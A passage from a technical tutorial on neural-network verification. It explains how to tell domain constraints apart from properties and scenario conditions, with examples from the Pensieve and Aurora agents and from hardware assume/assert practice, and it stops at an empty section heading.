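# Domain constraints in neural-network verification: separating what a system cannot do from what its agent should do

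## What a verification query asks, and where domain constraints enter it

Neural-network verification uses automated reasoning to determine whether a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some set. While testing tries inputs one at a time, a verifier works directly on the network's weights and either proves that no input in the set leads to misbehaviour or produces an input that does.

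A network accepts any list of numbers of the right length, but the system around it can supply only some of those lists. A video player, for instance, never reports a negative amount of stored video. A *domain constraint* (also called a system invariant) is a statement about inputs that the system makes true whatever the network decides. Adding such statements to a query keeps the verifier from searching through impossible cases. A *property* is a statement of how the network should behave. The verifier has to prove or refute it, so entering it as a constraint assumes the conclusion.

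### ReLU networks and queries

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which map an input x to f(Ax + b). In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to its weighted sum z, so it either passes z on unchanged or outputs zero. If we know which hidden neurons output zero, we can write the whole network as a linear function plus a constant.

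*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. For the input (1, 1), the first hidden layer computes ReLU(1 + 2 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5 + 1 + 2) = 0. The second hidden layer yields 0 and 9, and the output is −18.

A verification query asks whether any allowed input makes the output violate a property. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, build it from a network N, a condition on the input and a condition on the output, where the output condition normally describes the misbehaviour. The verifier looks for an input x that meets the input condition and whose output N(x) meets the output condition. It has two possible answers:

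- SAT, short for "satisfiable", means that such an input exists. The verifier returns one, and it serves as a counterexample to the property.
- UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds for every input that meets the input condition, even if there are infinitely many.

In practice, a tool may also run out of time. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) stopped each query after 600 seconds and recorded the unfinished ones as "unknown".

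To check whether the toy network's output is always positive, Eliyahu and colleagues place no condition on the input and ask whether the output can be zero or less. The answer is SAT, with (1, 1) as a counterexample. Now suppose the network is part of a system where its first input always lies between 0.5 and 1 and its second always lies between −2 and −1. Neither neuron in the first hidden layer can then receive a positive sum, so both output zero and the network always outputs 1. With these input bounds, the answer is UNSAT. In such a system, (1, 1) would be a *spurious counterexample*, an input on which the network violates the property but which the system could never produce.

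### How hard the question is

The problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. The NP-completeness claim goes back to *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which presented a solver for linear arithmetic extended with ReLU constraints.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in the original proof. To show that solutions are quick to check, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they gave no limit on how many digits the guessed numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. Fixing that pattern leaves a linear program (a set of linear equations and inequalities), which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes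 from the number of patterns, which can reach 2ⁿ for n neurons.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved NP-completeness for networks with at most four neurons per layer. Both results concern the worst case over a class of networks, so individual queries can still be easy. Kazak and colleagues' queries about a video-streaming network took about 40 seconds each on average. How long a query takes depends partly on the region of inputs it covers, since a smaller region can fix many neurons as on or off before the search begins.

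### Pensieve, an agent that acts repeatedly

Much of the work on domain constraints concerns *agents*, trained networks that map an observed state to an action. At each step, the agent observes the state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on both the action and outside events. Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a numerical reward.

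Pensieve, described in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017), is an agent of this kind for streaming video. A server stores a video as a series of chunks, each a few seconds long and available at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but a larger file. The player downloads chunks into a buffer and plays them from there. If the buffer runs empty, the video stalls. Before each download, Pensieve picks the bitrate of the next chunk. Its reward rises with the bitrate and falls with every stall and every jump in quality.

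The network reads 25 numbers, which fall into six groups.

| Group | Number of features | What the features hold |
|---|---|---|
| Last bitrate | 1 | The bitrate of the chunk just downloaded |
| Buffered seconds | 1 | Video downloaded but not yet played |
| Chunks remaining | 1 | Chunks left in the video |
| Past throughputs | 8 | Network speed during each of the last eight downloads |
| Past download times | 8 | Duration of each of those downloads |
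| Next chunk sizes | 6 | Size of the next chunk at each available bitrate |

It returns six scores, one for each of the bitrates 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 and 4300 kbps. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the buffer could hold 60 seconds of video, and the test video had 48 chunks of about four seconds each.

The original Pensieve turns its scores into probabilities and samples a bitrate from them. In verification work, the agent usually always takes the bitrate with the highest score instead. The two versions can behave differently. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021), proved that 1200 kbps never had the highest probability in situations that seemed ideal for it. Pensieve did occasionally choose that bitrate, but only because of the random sampling.

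Pensieve suits verification better than an image classifier does. Bollig points out that specifying exactly when a picture shows a dog is so hard that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Pensieve's inputs are quantities with names and units, so an engineer can state an expectation about them as a few inequalities. Verification is meant to check whether the agent meets that expectation in every state, which a good average reward does not guarantee.

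Verification is harder when a network makes repeated decisions, because each decision can affect the inputs to the next. A bitrate choice, for example, affects the later buffer level. A verifier can check t successive decisions by joining t copies of the network, but Eliyahu and colleagues note that this raises the worst-case complexity from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ. Bournez and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer every question about which states a repeatedly applied network can reach, even if the network is only four neurons wide. Most queries therefore concern one decision or a few.

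A query about one decision doesn't describe how its input came about, so the verifier treats the 25 features as 25 free numbers. It can combine a buffer of 10,000 seconds with a negative download time unless someone adds a constraint to exclude that combination, which the player cannot produce.

### What the system rules out and what the agent should do

Dethise and colleagues distinguish properties from domain constraints. Properties represent the behaviour expected of the agent, which the engineer wants to verify. Domain constraints are inherent in the system, and "a violation is not possible". In their example, a video client cannot hold more data than its buffer's maximum capacity, which gives an upper bound on the feature for buffered video.

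Pensieve's training simulator shows why that bound does not depend on the agent. When the buffer has no room for another chunk, the simulator pauses requests for 500 milliseconds and then tries again, whichever bitrate the network has picked. By contrast, nothing in the player enforces an expectation such as "choose the lowest bitrate when the buffer is nearly empty", so a badly trained network can violate it.

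According to Dethise and colleagues, the most common domain constraints are limited ranges, like that of the buffer, and discrete values, like the six possible entries for the last bitrate. They say that such constraints can significantly reduce the search space and speed up verification. Any constraint that excludes inputs reduces the search space by definition. Whether it also speeds up verification has to be tested, and their experiments don't compare verification with and without the constraints.

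Their tool encodes constraints and properties with the same building blocks. An engineer bounds a variable with the same operator whether the bound reflects the size of the buffer or a situation the engineer wants to examine. The solver receives a list of inequalities without any record of where each came from, so whoever writes the query has to keep constraints and properties separate.

### The query in four parts

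Dethise and colleagues write their query as pre(x) ∧ y = NN(x) ∧ ¬post(y), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The precondition pre(x) gathers everything that the query says about the input. For the present purpose it helps to split it in two:

D(x) ∧ S(x) ∧ y = N(x) ∧ ¬Q(y)

D stands for the domain constraints. S stands for the *scenario conditions*, the restrictions that pick out the situations a property is about. The term y = N(x) ties the output to the input through the network, and Q is the property, which the query negates because the verifier searches for a violation. (Kazak and colleagues use the letter Q for the violation itself, so their formula has no "not" sign.)

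One of the expectations that Kazak and colleagues checked makes a good example. When the buffer holds less than four seconds of video, and the recent chunks all came at the lowest bitrate and still took more than four seconds each to download, Pensieve should choose the lowest bitrate. In the four-part form, with the buffer from the experiments of Mao and colleagues, it looks like this:

- D(x): the buffer holds between 0 and 60 seconds; the last bitrate is one of the six; the number of chunks remaining is a whole number from 0 to 48; no throughput, download time or chunk size is negative.
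- S(x): the buffer holds less than 4 seconds; the last bitrate is 300 kbps; each of the eight past download times exceeds 4 seconds.
- y = N(x): the six scores in y are the ones that Pensieve computes from x.
- ¬Q(y): at least one of the other five bitrates scores higher than 300 kbps.

In plain English, the query is whether the player can ever be in a state where less than four seconds of video are left, the last chunk had a bitrate of 300 kbps, each of the last eight chunks took more than four seconds to arrive, and Pensieve still prefers a bitrate above 300 kbps. UNSAT would mean that it cannot, while SAT would come with all 25 numbers of an input that meets these conditions.

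Kazak and colleagues got SAT. They warned against reading too much into it, since the result depends on the network's training data and training time, and some deployed systems have hand-written rules that override the network in such cases. Their verifier also could not express one constraint in D, that a past download's throughput multiplied by its duration equals the chunk's size, because it could not handle a product of two variables. They worked around this with 160 queries, each with fixed download times and throughputs limited to a realistic range for those times. Without some such restriction, the solver could have paired a very slow download with a very fast connection, giving a counterexample that could not occur in a real player.

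In this example the upper limit of 60 seconds is redundant, because S already keeps the buffer below four seconds. The limit matters in another query, where Eliyahu and colleagues checked that Pensieve does not stay at the lowest bitrate when downloads are fast and the buffer holds *at least* four seconds. That condition sets no upper limit, so the only one comes from the buffer's capacity.

Leaving a true constraint out of D cannot make an UNSAT answer wrong. If no input at all violates the property in the given scenario, then no input that can actually occur violates it. Dethise and colleagues used this to strengthen their result on the 1200 kbps bitrate. They fixed the four most recent throughput measurements at 1200 kbps, left every other feature unbounded, and still proved that this bitrate never scored highest. However, a missing constraint can lengthen the search and produce spurious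 counterexamples that an engineer has to recognise and discard.

Putting a false statement into D is worse. If an engineer enters 30 seconds as the capacity of a buffer that can hold 60, the verifier never examines the states with more than 30 seconds buffered, and it can return UNSAT even though the agent misbehaves in one of them.

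## Telling a domain constraint from a property

An engineer has to separate constraints from properties before entering them in a query, and their wording does little to distinguish them. "The buffer holds at most 60 seconds" and "the agent picks at most 750 kbps" have the same form, but the first is a constraint that the player enforces, while the second is a property that holds only if the network has learned it.

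### Three questions

1. What makes the statement true? If the answer is physics, arithmetic or code outside the network, the statement holds whatever the network computes, and it is a domain constraint. If it holds only because the agent chooses well, it is a property.
2. Can a program check it before the agent decides? A domain constraint concerns the input alone, so the answer has to be yes. A statement about the bitrate that the agent is about to choose cannot be a domain constraint.
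3. What would a violation mean? A violated property is a bug in the agent. A violated domain constraint is either impossible or a fault in the code that should enforce it.

Dethise and colleagues use the timing test when they bound Pensieve's throughput and buffer, since such limits "can be checked before observing a decision of the agent". Every domain constraint must pass this test, but scenario conditions and operating assumptions pass it too, because they also concern only the input. Nothing guarantees that a scenario condition holds in general, and an input that fails it is just a different case. An *operating assumption* is a statement about the environment that usually holds but can fail without a fault in any code, for example when the connection is worse than usual.

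The table below applies the questions to Pensieve and to Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. The version of Aurora that Eliyahu and colleagues verified takes 30 numbers as input, three for each of its last ten sending rates. The three are the latency ratio (the measured delay divided by the shortest delay so far), the sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets that arrived), and the latency gradient (which indicates whether the delay is rising or falling).

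| Statement | What makes it true | What a violation would mean | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve's buffer holds at most 60 seconds | The player pauses requests when the buffer is full | Fault in the player | Domain constraint |
| The last bitrate is one of six values | The server offers only six versions of each chunk | Fault in the player or server | Domain constraint |
| The throughput of a completed download is positive | Physics: some data arrived in a finite time | Impossible | Domain constraint |
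| Throughput times download time equals chunk size | Arithmetic: throughput is size divided by time | Impossible, if the player measures correctly | Domain constraint |
| Aurora's latency ratio is at least 1 | Arithmetic: no delay is shorter than the shortest so far | Impossible | Domain constraint |
| Aurora's latency ratio is at most 1.01 | Nothing: the engineer wants cases with little delay | A different case | Scenario condition |
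| Pensieve's buffer holds at least 4 seconds | Nothing: the engineer wants cases with video in reserve | A different case | Scenario condition |
| The link loses fewer than 5% of packets | The usual state of the network | A worse connection than expected | Operating assumption |
| Pensieve does not choose the lowest bitrate when downloads are fast | Only the agent's training | Bug in the agent | Property |
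| Aurora slows down when at least half of its packets are lost | Only the agent's training | Bug in the agent | Property |

### Statements that are hard to place

A property stated in everyday English often includes a condition on the scenario. In "Pensieve does not choose the lowest bitrate when downloads are fast", the words after "when" describe the input and belong in S, while the rest describes the output and belongs in Q. "Fast" also needs a definition, and Eliyahu and colleagues took it to mean that a chunk arrives in less time than it takes to play.

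A single interval can also combine two classes. Several of the Aurora queries limit every latency ratio to between 1.00 and 1.01. The lower bound follows from the definition of the ratio, but the upper bound is a choice, and Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of such constants "fairly ad hoc". An engineer could replace 1.01 with 1.05 and get a different, equally legitimate query, but replacing 1.00 with 0.9 would only add inputs that Aurora can never receive.

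Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, verified agents that steer an endoscope through a simulated colon. The agent sees the camera image as 16 squares, each with an average brightness that the software scales to between 0 and 1. That range is a domain constraint. In the queries, a brightness of 0.8 to 1 marks a square where the wall is close, and 0 to 0.6 marks a clear one. The agent must not steer towards the bright side, and three of the 300 agents never did. The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 are scenario conditions. A square at 0.7 falls into neither range, so the proofs do not cover an image that contains one. A reader who mistook the thresholds for domain constraints would think that the proofs covered every image the camera can produce. The queries also rely on the operating assumption that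 bright squares mean a nearby wall, which no query about the network alone can test.

Even a constraint based on a physical fact must be worded carefully. Dethise and colleagues write that throughput is always positive, which is true of a completed download. But Pensieve's input describes eight downloads, most of which have not happened yet at the start of a video, and Eliyahu and colleagues set those entries to zero. It is safe to require that no throughput is negative, but requiring all eight to exceed zero would exclude the first seven decisions after the opening chunk.

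Aurora's sending ratio raises a similar problem. Although every packet that arrives must have been sent, the ratio can fall below 1 if the software counts packets over short intervals, because a packet sent in one interval may arrive in the next. An engineer has to check how the code counts packets before entering a lower bound of 1 as a domain constraint.

Code can also enforce a guarantee after the network has made its decision. Eliyahu and colleagues found that DeepRM, a network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, can try to start a job when the processors and memory are already full. In *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, Wei, Jia and colleagues describe override rules, which replace an invalid output with a valid one. With such a rule, "no job starts without free resources" is true of the whole scheduler. For the network it is still a property,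 because the rule acts only after the network has decided. To verify the two together, an engineer has to model the rule alongside y = N(x). Entering the rule's effect as a restriction on the network's output would leave out the invalid decisions that the rule corrects.

Whether a statement is a domain constraint can depend on what the engineer is asking. Throughput times download time equals chunk size if the player reports both measurements correctly. Dethise and colleagues asked whether Pensieve's decision would change if some features took arbitrary values, for example because of inaccurate measurements. For that query, the equation is not a domain constraint, because an inaccurate measurement can violate it.

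### Statements of fact and statements of desire

Software engineers drew this distinction long before anyone verified a video-streaming network. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine, which is the software to be built, from the environment in which it will run. An *environment assertion* states a fact about the environment that holds whatever the machine does. A *requirement* is a condition we want the machine to make true. Jackson borrows two terms from grammar, calling environment assertions "indicative" because they describe how the world is, and requirements "optative" because they describe how we would like it to be.

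Jackson developed the idea with Pamela Zave, who dates their first joint paper on it to the early 1990s. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions from their later work, describes an indicative statement as one about the environment "without or in spite of the machine". "In spite of" fits Pensieve's buffer limit because the player will not exceed it even if the network keeps choosing bitrates as though the player could.

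Jackson uses a lift to show how the two kinds of statement work together. The requirement is that the car stops at the floor, but the software can only read sensors and switch the motor. Two facts about the equipment close the gap. The floor's sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. In general, Jackson requires that

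E, Spec ⊢ R

where E is the environment assertion, Spec is the specification of the software, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that R follows from the other two. If E is false, the argument fails even though the software is correct. Suppose that a worn brake let the car rise 12 inches instead of 8. The same software would then stop it 3.75 inches above the floor.

van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, divides the statements of fact further. A "domain property" holds because of a natural law. A "domain hypothesis", such as "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°", need not always hold. These correspond roughly to domain constraints and operating assumptions. The vocabulary is confusing, because his domain properties are facts about the world, while a property in neural-network verification is something we want from the agent. His work also suggests a practical test.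 People can negotiate or weaken a statement of what they want, but they can't negotiate a fact. A product manager may decide that Pensieve can choose the lowest bitrate a little more often, but no such decision changes the relation between size, time and throughput.

van Lamsweerde also gives an example of how a plausible "fact" can be wrong. A controller releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. Starting the air conditioner speeds up the engine too. On a hot day, the controller can meet its specification exactly and still release the brake of a car whose driver does not want to move.

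Most of this carries over to learned agents if we treat only the trained network as the machine. The player's handwritten code is then part of the environment, even if the same company wrote it, because it works the same way whatever the network's weights are. Programmers write ordinary software to meet a specification, but nobody specifies a trained network's individual decisions, so the weights take the specification's place in the argument. D, S and y = N(x) must together entail Q, and the verifier determines whether they do.

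Jackson adds that an environment assertion must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running. This is particularly difficult for an assumption like 5% packet loss, because a sender that transmits too fast can overload the link and cause losses itself. Measurements taken with an older, more cautious sender don't show that losses will stay below 5% once Aurora controls the rate.

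### "Assume" and "assert" in hardware verification

Chip designers write the distinction into their code. In SystemVerilog, a language for describing and checking circuits, `assume` introduces a condition that the verification tool takes for granted, and `assert` introduces one that it has to prove. Engelhardt, in *Assertion-Based Formal Debugging During RTL Development*, gives a minimal example. A circuit has inputs a and b and computes the output o = a xor b, which is 1 exactly when a and b differ. The engineer assumes that b is 0 and asserts that o equals a. The tool turns this into three equations for a solver:

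- o = a xor b, from the circuit
- b = 0, from the assumption
- o ≠ a, from the negated assertion

No values satisfy the circuit, the assumption and the negated assertion together, so the assertion holds. A neural-network query has the same structure, with y = N(x) in place of the circuit, D in place of the assumption and ¬Q in place of the negated assertion.

SystemVerilog also has a keyword, `restrict`, for scenario conditions. Ben Cohen explains on Verification Academy, a forum for chip engineers, that `assume` defines which input states are legal, while `restrict` limits a run to some of the legal ones. For example, a cache controller either finds the requested data in fast memory or fetches it from main memory. An engineer might restrict one run to the first case and another run to the second, and needs both proofs because both cases are legal.

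Engelhardt illustrates `assume` and `restrict` with the circuit for a small video game. The solver had to find a sequence of button presses that wins. At first it won in step 1, because nothing fixed the initial contents of the circuit's memory and the solver set them to the winning state. Engelhardt added the assumption that the circuit begins with a reset, and the solver then won in step 15 by activating a debugging unit that moves the player around the map. The real circuit can do that, so an `assume` excluding it would have been false. Engelhardt used `restrict` instead, and the solver found a proper solution that took 36 steps.

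The same statement can be an assumption for one component and an assertion for its neighbour. The game circuit assumes that the player never presses two direction buttons at once. Those signals come from a separate button handler, so Engelhardt recommends asserting the condition there. Similarly, Pensieve's 60-second limit is a domain constraint in a query about the network, but a requirement for whoever writes the video player, who can test or prove it. Engelhardt's tools also check every `assume` during simulation. An engineer can likewise run a simulator such as Pensieve's to check whether any state breaks a supposed constraint.

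This method has a limit when the agent depends on the outside world. Nobody can prove an assertion about the Internet, so the 5% loss limit remains an assumption. In Verification Academy's *Formal verification assumption vs modeling*, one contributor suggests writing assumptions that do not always hold into the property itself. For Aurora, the result would read "if losses stay below 5%, the agent does such and such". Anyone who reads the property then also sees the condition. The solver's task stays the same, because "D and A together imply Q" is logically equivalent to "D implies that if A then Q".

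Neural-network verification usually puts all of these statements in one place. Corsi and colleagues define a precondition as the "admissible input configurations that are of interest", which covers both legal inputs and chosen scenarios. Wei and colleagues likewise specify one set of inputs and one set of permitted outputs. To preserve the distinction, an engineer can keep D and S in separate files or functions and join them only when building the query.

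### What each mistake does to the verdict

Let A be the set of inputs that can occur, D the set that satisfies the constraints in the query, and V the set of inputs in the chosen scenario on which the network violates the property. We want to know whether A and V overlap, but the verifier determines whether D and V overlap.

If every constraint is true, each input that can occur satisfies all of them, so A lies inside D. An UNSAT answer means that D contains no violation, so A contains none either. A SAT answer does not carry over to A, because the violating input may lie outside A.

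Dethise and colleagues found a real case of this in their experiments on arbitrary feature values. They took one Pensieve input with constant throughput and found that the decision could change when all eight throughput values were free to vary, but not when only one was free and the others were fixed. The smaller set of inputs is part of the larger one, so all the violations lay outside the smaller set. For chunk sizes, they proved that the decision could not change even when all the sizes were free to vary, including when the next chunk was as large at 750 kbps as at 4300 kbps. The proof also covers all ordinary combinations of sizes, so an engineer doesn't need a constraint to relate the sizes to one another.

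A missing constraint makes D larger than necessary, so it can cause only false alarms and delay. A false constraint removes part of A from D, so any violation in that part goes unnoticed.

The toy network from Eliyahu and colleagues always gives a positive output when its first input is between 0.5 and 1 and its second is between −2 and −1. Suppose the second input can actually go up to 0, but the engineer has entered −1 as its upper limit by mistake. The verifier still returns UNSAT. But for the input (1, 0), which the system can produce, the first hidden layer computes 2 and 0, the second computes 0 and 3, and the output is −6. The verifier's answer doesn't reveal this input.

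An operating assumption in D can cause the same problem. If a link loses fewer than 5% of its packets, more than 95 of every 100 arrive, so the sending ratio is below 100/95, or about 1.053. One of the Aurora queries concerns heavy losses and requires every sending ratio to be at least 2. No number satisfies both conditions, so with the loss limit in D the answer would be UNSAT for any network. Without that limit, Eliyahu and colleagues got SAT, because their version of Aurora, which they had retrained with ReLU neurons, could keep its sending rate unchanged despite high losses. The loss limit would have replaced this useful counterexample with a *vacuous proof*, an UNSAT answer that comes from excluding every case of interest.

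A false constraint cannot create a counterexample, because it only removes inputs. But a query can be missing one constraint and include another that is false. Then a SAT answer may be a false alarm, and a real violation may exist despite an UNSAT answer.

Engineers are most tempted to add constraints when a proof won't finish. Tech Design Forum's *Formal fundamentals* describes a chip engineer who had too few proofs and so "added some constraints, got all proofs and moved on". The article calls this very dangerous. It is safer to add only the constraints that someone can justify, and to leave out a doubtful one until a counterexample shows that the query needs it. If the query is UNSAT without the constraint, no one has to settle whether it is true.

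Entering the property itself as a constraint is the extreme case. The query becomes

D(x) ∧ S(x) ∧ y = N(x) ∧ Q(y) ∧ ¬Q(y)

and no output can both satisfy and violate Q. The answer is UNSAT before the weights play any part, so a network with random weights would pass as easily as a trained one. In Engelhardt's circuit, the same mistake would mean assuming that o equals a and then asking the solver for a case where it doesn't.

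Few engineers would write the query that way, but a circular assumption can also enter through the input. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that Pensieve does not stay at the lowest bitrate when downloads are fast, and adds the constraint "if recent downloads were fast, the last bitrate was above 300 kbps". This constraint concerns only the input, and a program can check it before the next decision, but it holds only if the agent has already behaved well. In the counterexamples of Eliyahu and colleagues, Pensieve chose 300 kbps for every chunk after the first, although downloads were fast. The constraint would exclude every state in those runs after the agent's first bad choice. Because it depends on the agent's earlier actions, the engineer would have to prove it separately over successive decisions before using it as a constraint.

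## Finding the constraints in designs, code and data

A trained network doesn't come with a list of limits on its inputs. Users of the tool that Zangooei and colleagues published in 2026 supply an operating range for every feature. An engineer can take these ranges from the definitions of the features, from the code that produces them, or from records of past inputs. A limit that follows from a definition holds as long as the software computes the feature as defined. A limit in code holds until someone changes the code or its settings. Recorded data give the weakest support, because they show only which inputs have occurred so far.

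### Definitions and units

Some bounds follow from what a feature means. A count is a whole number and cannot be negative, and a share of a total lies between 0 and 1. These bounds require no measurement, but they depend on the feature's exact definition. In the version of Aurora that Eliyahu and colleagues verified, the sending ratio is packets sent divided by packets acknowledged, which is normally at least 1. The version that Zangooei and colleagues verified uses the inverse, which is normally at most 1. If an engineer copied the lower bound of 1 from the first project to the second, the only value left would be exactly 1, and verification would cover only connections that lose no packets.

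The bound must also be in the units that the network receives. Suppose a player divides the buffer level by 10 before passing it to the network, so that 60 seconds becomes 6. An upper limit of 60 would be true but nearly useless, since it would allow buffers of up to 600 seconds. The opposite mistake, entering 6 for a network that receives seconds, would exclude nine tenths of the buffer's range from verification.

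Definitions often fix only one end of a range. Throughput cannot be negative, but its definition gives no maximum. The number of chunks remaining is at least 0, but the upper limit of 48 comes from the single video, 193 seconds long, that Mao and colleagues used for testing, and a feature film has many more chunks.

### Limits in code

Pensieve's 60-second buffer limit is a setting, and another operator could raise it to 120 seconds without changing the neural network. A proof that relies on the 60-second limit would not cover a player with the higher limit, so the engineer should record the setting along with the proof.

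Reading the design can also reveal constraints that a feature's name doesn't suggest. Videos offer different bitrates, and Mao and colleagues wanted one network to handle every video. They gave the network a fixed slot for each bitrate that might occur and filled the unused slots with zeros. In that version of Pensieve, a feature for the size of the next chunk is therefore either 0 or the size of a real chunk, never a small number in between.

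Normalisation, which rescales a feature before the network receives it, needs a closer look. Dethise and colleagues give a feature normalised to between 0 and 1 as an example of a limited range, but whether code guarantees that range depends on the formula. A common one is

z = (x − min) / (max − min)

with the minimum and maximum fixed in advance. If they are 0 and 6 Mbit/s, a connection of 9 Mbit/s gives z = 1.5. The formula changes the scale without imposing a limit. A clamp, which replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0, does impose one.

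Zangooei and colleagues report that the inputs to CMARS, an agent that allocates radio capacity in mobile networks, are normalised to between 0 and 1 "based on expected operational limits". Unless the code also clamps the inputs, this range is an assumption about operating conditions, and an unusually busy cell could exceed it.

### Inferring constraints from a dataset

When neither definitions nor code supply a limit, an engineer can look at recorded inputs. Dethise and colleagues describe an automatic procedure:

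1. For each variable, collect all the values in the dataset.
2. Count the distinct values.
3. If there are fewer than a chosen threshold, treat the variable as discrete and allow only the values seen.
4. Otherwise, use the lowest and highest values as bounds.

The following invented table has eight records from different streaming sessions. A player could log the fifth column, the size of the chunk just downloaded, though it is not one of Pensieve's features.

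| Buffer (s) | Last bitrate (kbps) | Throughput (Mbit/s) | Download time (s) | Downloaded size (Mbit) | Next size at 2850 kbps (Mbit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 300 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| 12 | 750 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 18 | 750 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 11.6 |
| 26 | 1850 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| 38 | 1850 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| 22 | 750 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0 |
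| 31 | 1850 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |

With a threshold of 5, only the last bitrate counts as discrete.

| Variable | Distinct values | Inferred constraint | What the system guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | 8 | 5 to 38 | 0 to 60 |
| Last bitrate | 3 | 300, 750 or 1850 | One of six bitrates |
| Throughput | 8 | 0.5 to 4.0 | Not negative |
| Download time | 8 | 1.4 to 3.0 | Not negative |
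| Downloaded size | 7 | 1.2 to 7.5 | Throughput times download time |
| Next size at 2850 kbps | 6 | 0 to 11.8 | 0 or the size of a real chunk |

Dethise and colleagues suggest that engineers encode by hand two kinds of constraint that the procedure can miss. The first limits a variable to separate intervals. In the last column, every value is either 0 or at least 10.9, but the inferred range also allows a chunk of 5 Mbit. The second relates several variables. Every row satisfies throughput × time = size, but the inferred bounds allow a throughput of 4.0, a time of 3.0 and a size of 1.2 together, although that throughput and time imply a chunk of 12 Mbit. Omitting either kind, like omitting any constraint, can cause false alarms but not a wrong proof.

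The ranges that are too narrow do more harm. The log contains no buffer above 38 seconds and no last bitrate of 4300 kbps, but both can occur, and a query with these constraints would exclude them. Raising the threshold makes this worse. At 7, the last column would also become discrete, and the query would exclude a chunk of 11.0 Mbit because none of the eight records has one.

The agent's behaviour can also shape the data. Because Pensieve so rarely prefers 1200 kbps, a log from the version that always takes the highest score might never show that value as the last bitrate. The inferred set would then be true only because of the agent's own choices, which the query is supposed to examine. The procedure of Dethise and colleagues also covers output variables, where the danger is more direct. If an observed bound on one of the network's scores were entered as a constraint, it would exclude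 any violation in which the score goes beyond that bound.

Ranges can affect a result even when they don't change whether it is SAT or UNSAT. Dethise and colleagues measured how far an attacker would have to alter Pensieve's inputs to change its decision, as a fraction of each feature's range. In one case, an attacker who controlled only the buffer feature needed a change of 0.335, which is about 20 seconds of video if the range is 60 seconds. With the 33-second range from the invented log, the same 20 seconds would be 0.61, and the network would look nearly twice as robust.

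### Why an observed range is not an invariant

Even a large dataset rarely contains the most extreme value possible. Suppose that n values come independently from one continuous distribution, and then one more arrives. Each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). It is the smallest with the same probability. It therefore falls outside the observed range with probability

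2/(n + 1).

For the eight records above, that is 2/9, or about 22%. For 10,000 records, it is about 0.02%.

The more features a network has, the more likely it is to receive a value outside its recorded range. With 10,000 records and 25 continuous features, the probability that at least one feature is out of range is at most 25 × 2/10,001, or about one decision in 200 (0.5%). The probability is lower if the features tend to reach their extremes together, because a single input then contains several of the out-of-range values. Over a video of 48 chunks, the probability that at least one decision involves an out-of-range value could be as high as 24%.

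A verifier that searches only the observed ranges never examines these inputs. They include the slowest downloads and the emptiest buffers, when a bad decision is most likely to stall the video. More data lowers the bound only slowly. For 25 features, an engineer would need about 50 million records to bring it down to one in a million. The formula also doesn't show how far outside the range the next value will be.

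Real records are seldom independent. Consecutive downloads in one session use the same connection, so their throughputs tend to be similar. At 48 chunks per video, 10,000 records come from only about 208 videos. If throughput hardly changed within each video, the log would hold about 208 independent values, and the probability for that one feature would be close to 1% instead of 0.02%.

The calculation also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Mao and colleagues kept only network traces with an average throughput below 6 Mbit/s and a minimum above 0.2 Mbit/s, to avoid cases where the highest bitrate is always best or where the network can't support any bitrate for long. That is reasonable for training, but a lower bound of 0.2 Mbit/s inferred from these traces would be a result of the filtering, not a limit of real networks. For a viewer with a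 steady 100 Mbit/s connection, the throughput could be outside the inferred range at every decision.

The range of measured throughput can change even when the connection stays the same. Mao and colleagues streamed their test video over a 6 Mbit/s link at several fixed bitrates. Measured throughput was lower at low bitrates when the server used a common setting that makes a connection start slowly again after each pause. With the setting off, the measurements matched the link's capacity at every bitrate. An operator who changes this setting therefore changes the distribution of the throughput feature. Retraining the agent also changes it if the setting stays on and the new version chooses low bitrates more often.

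### Automatic detection of invariants in software

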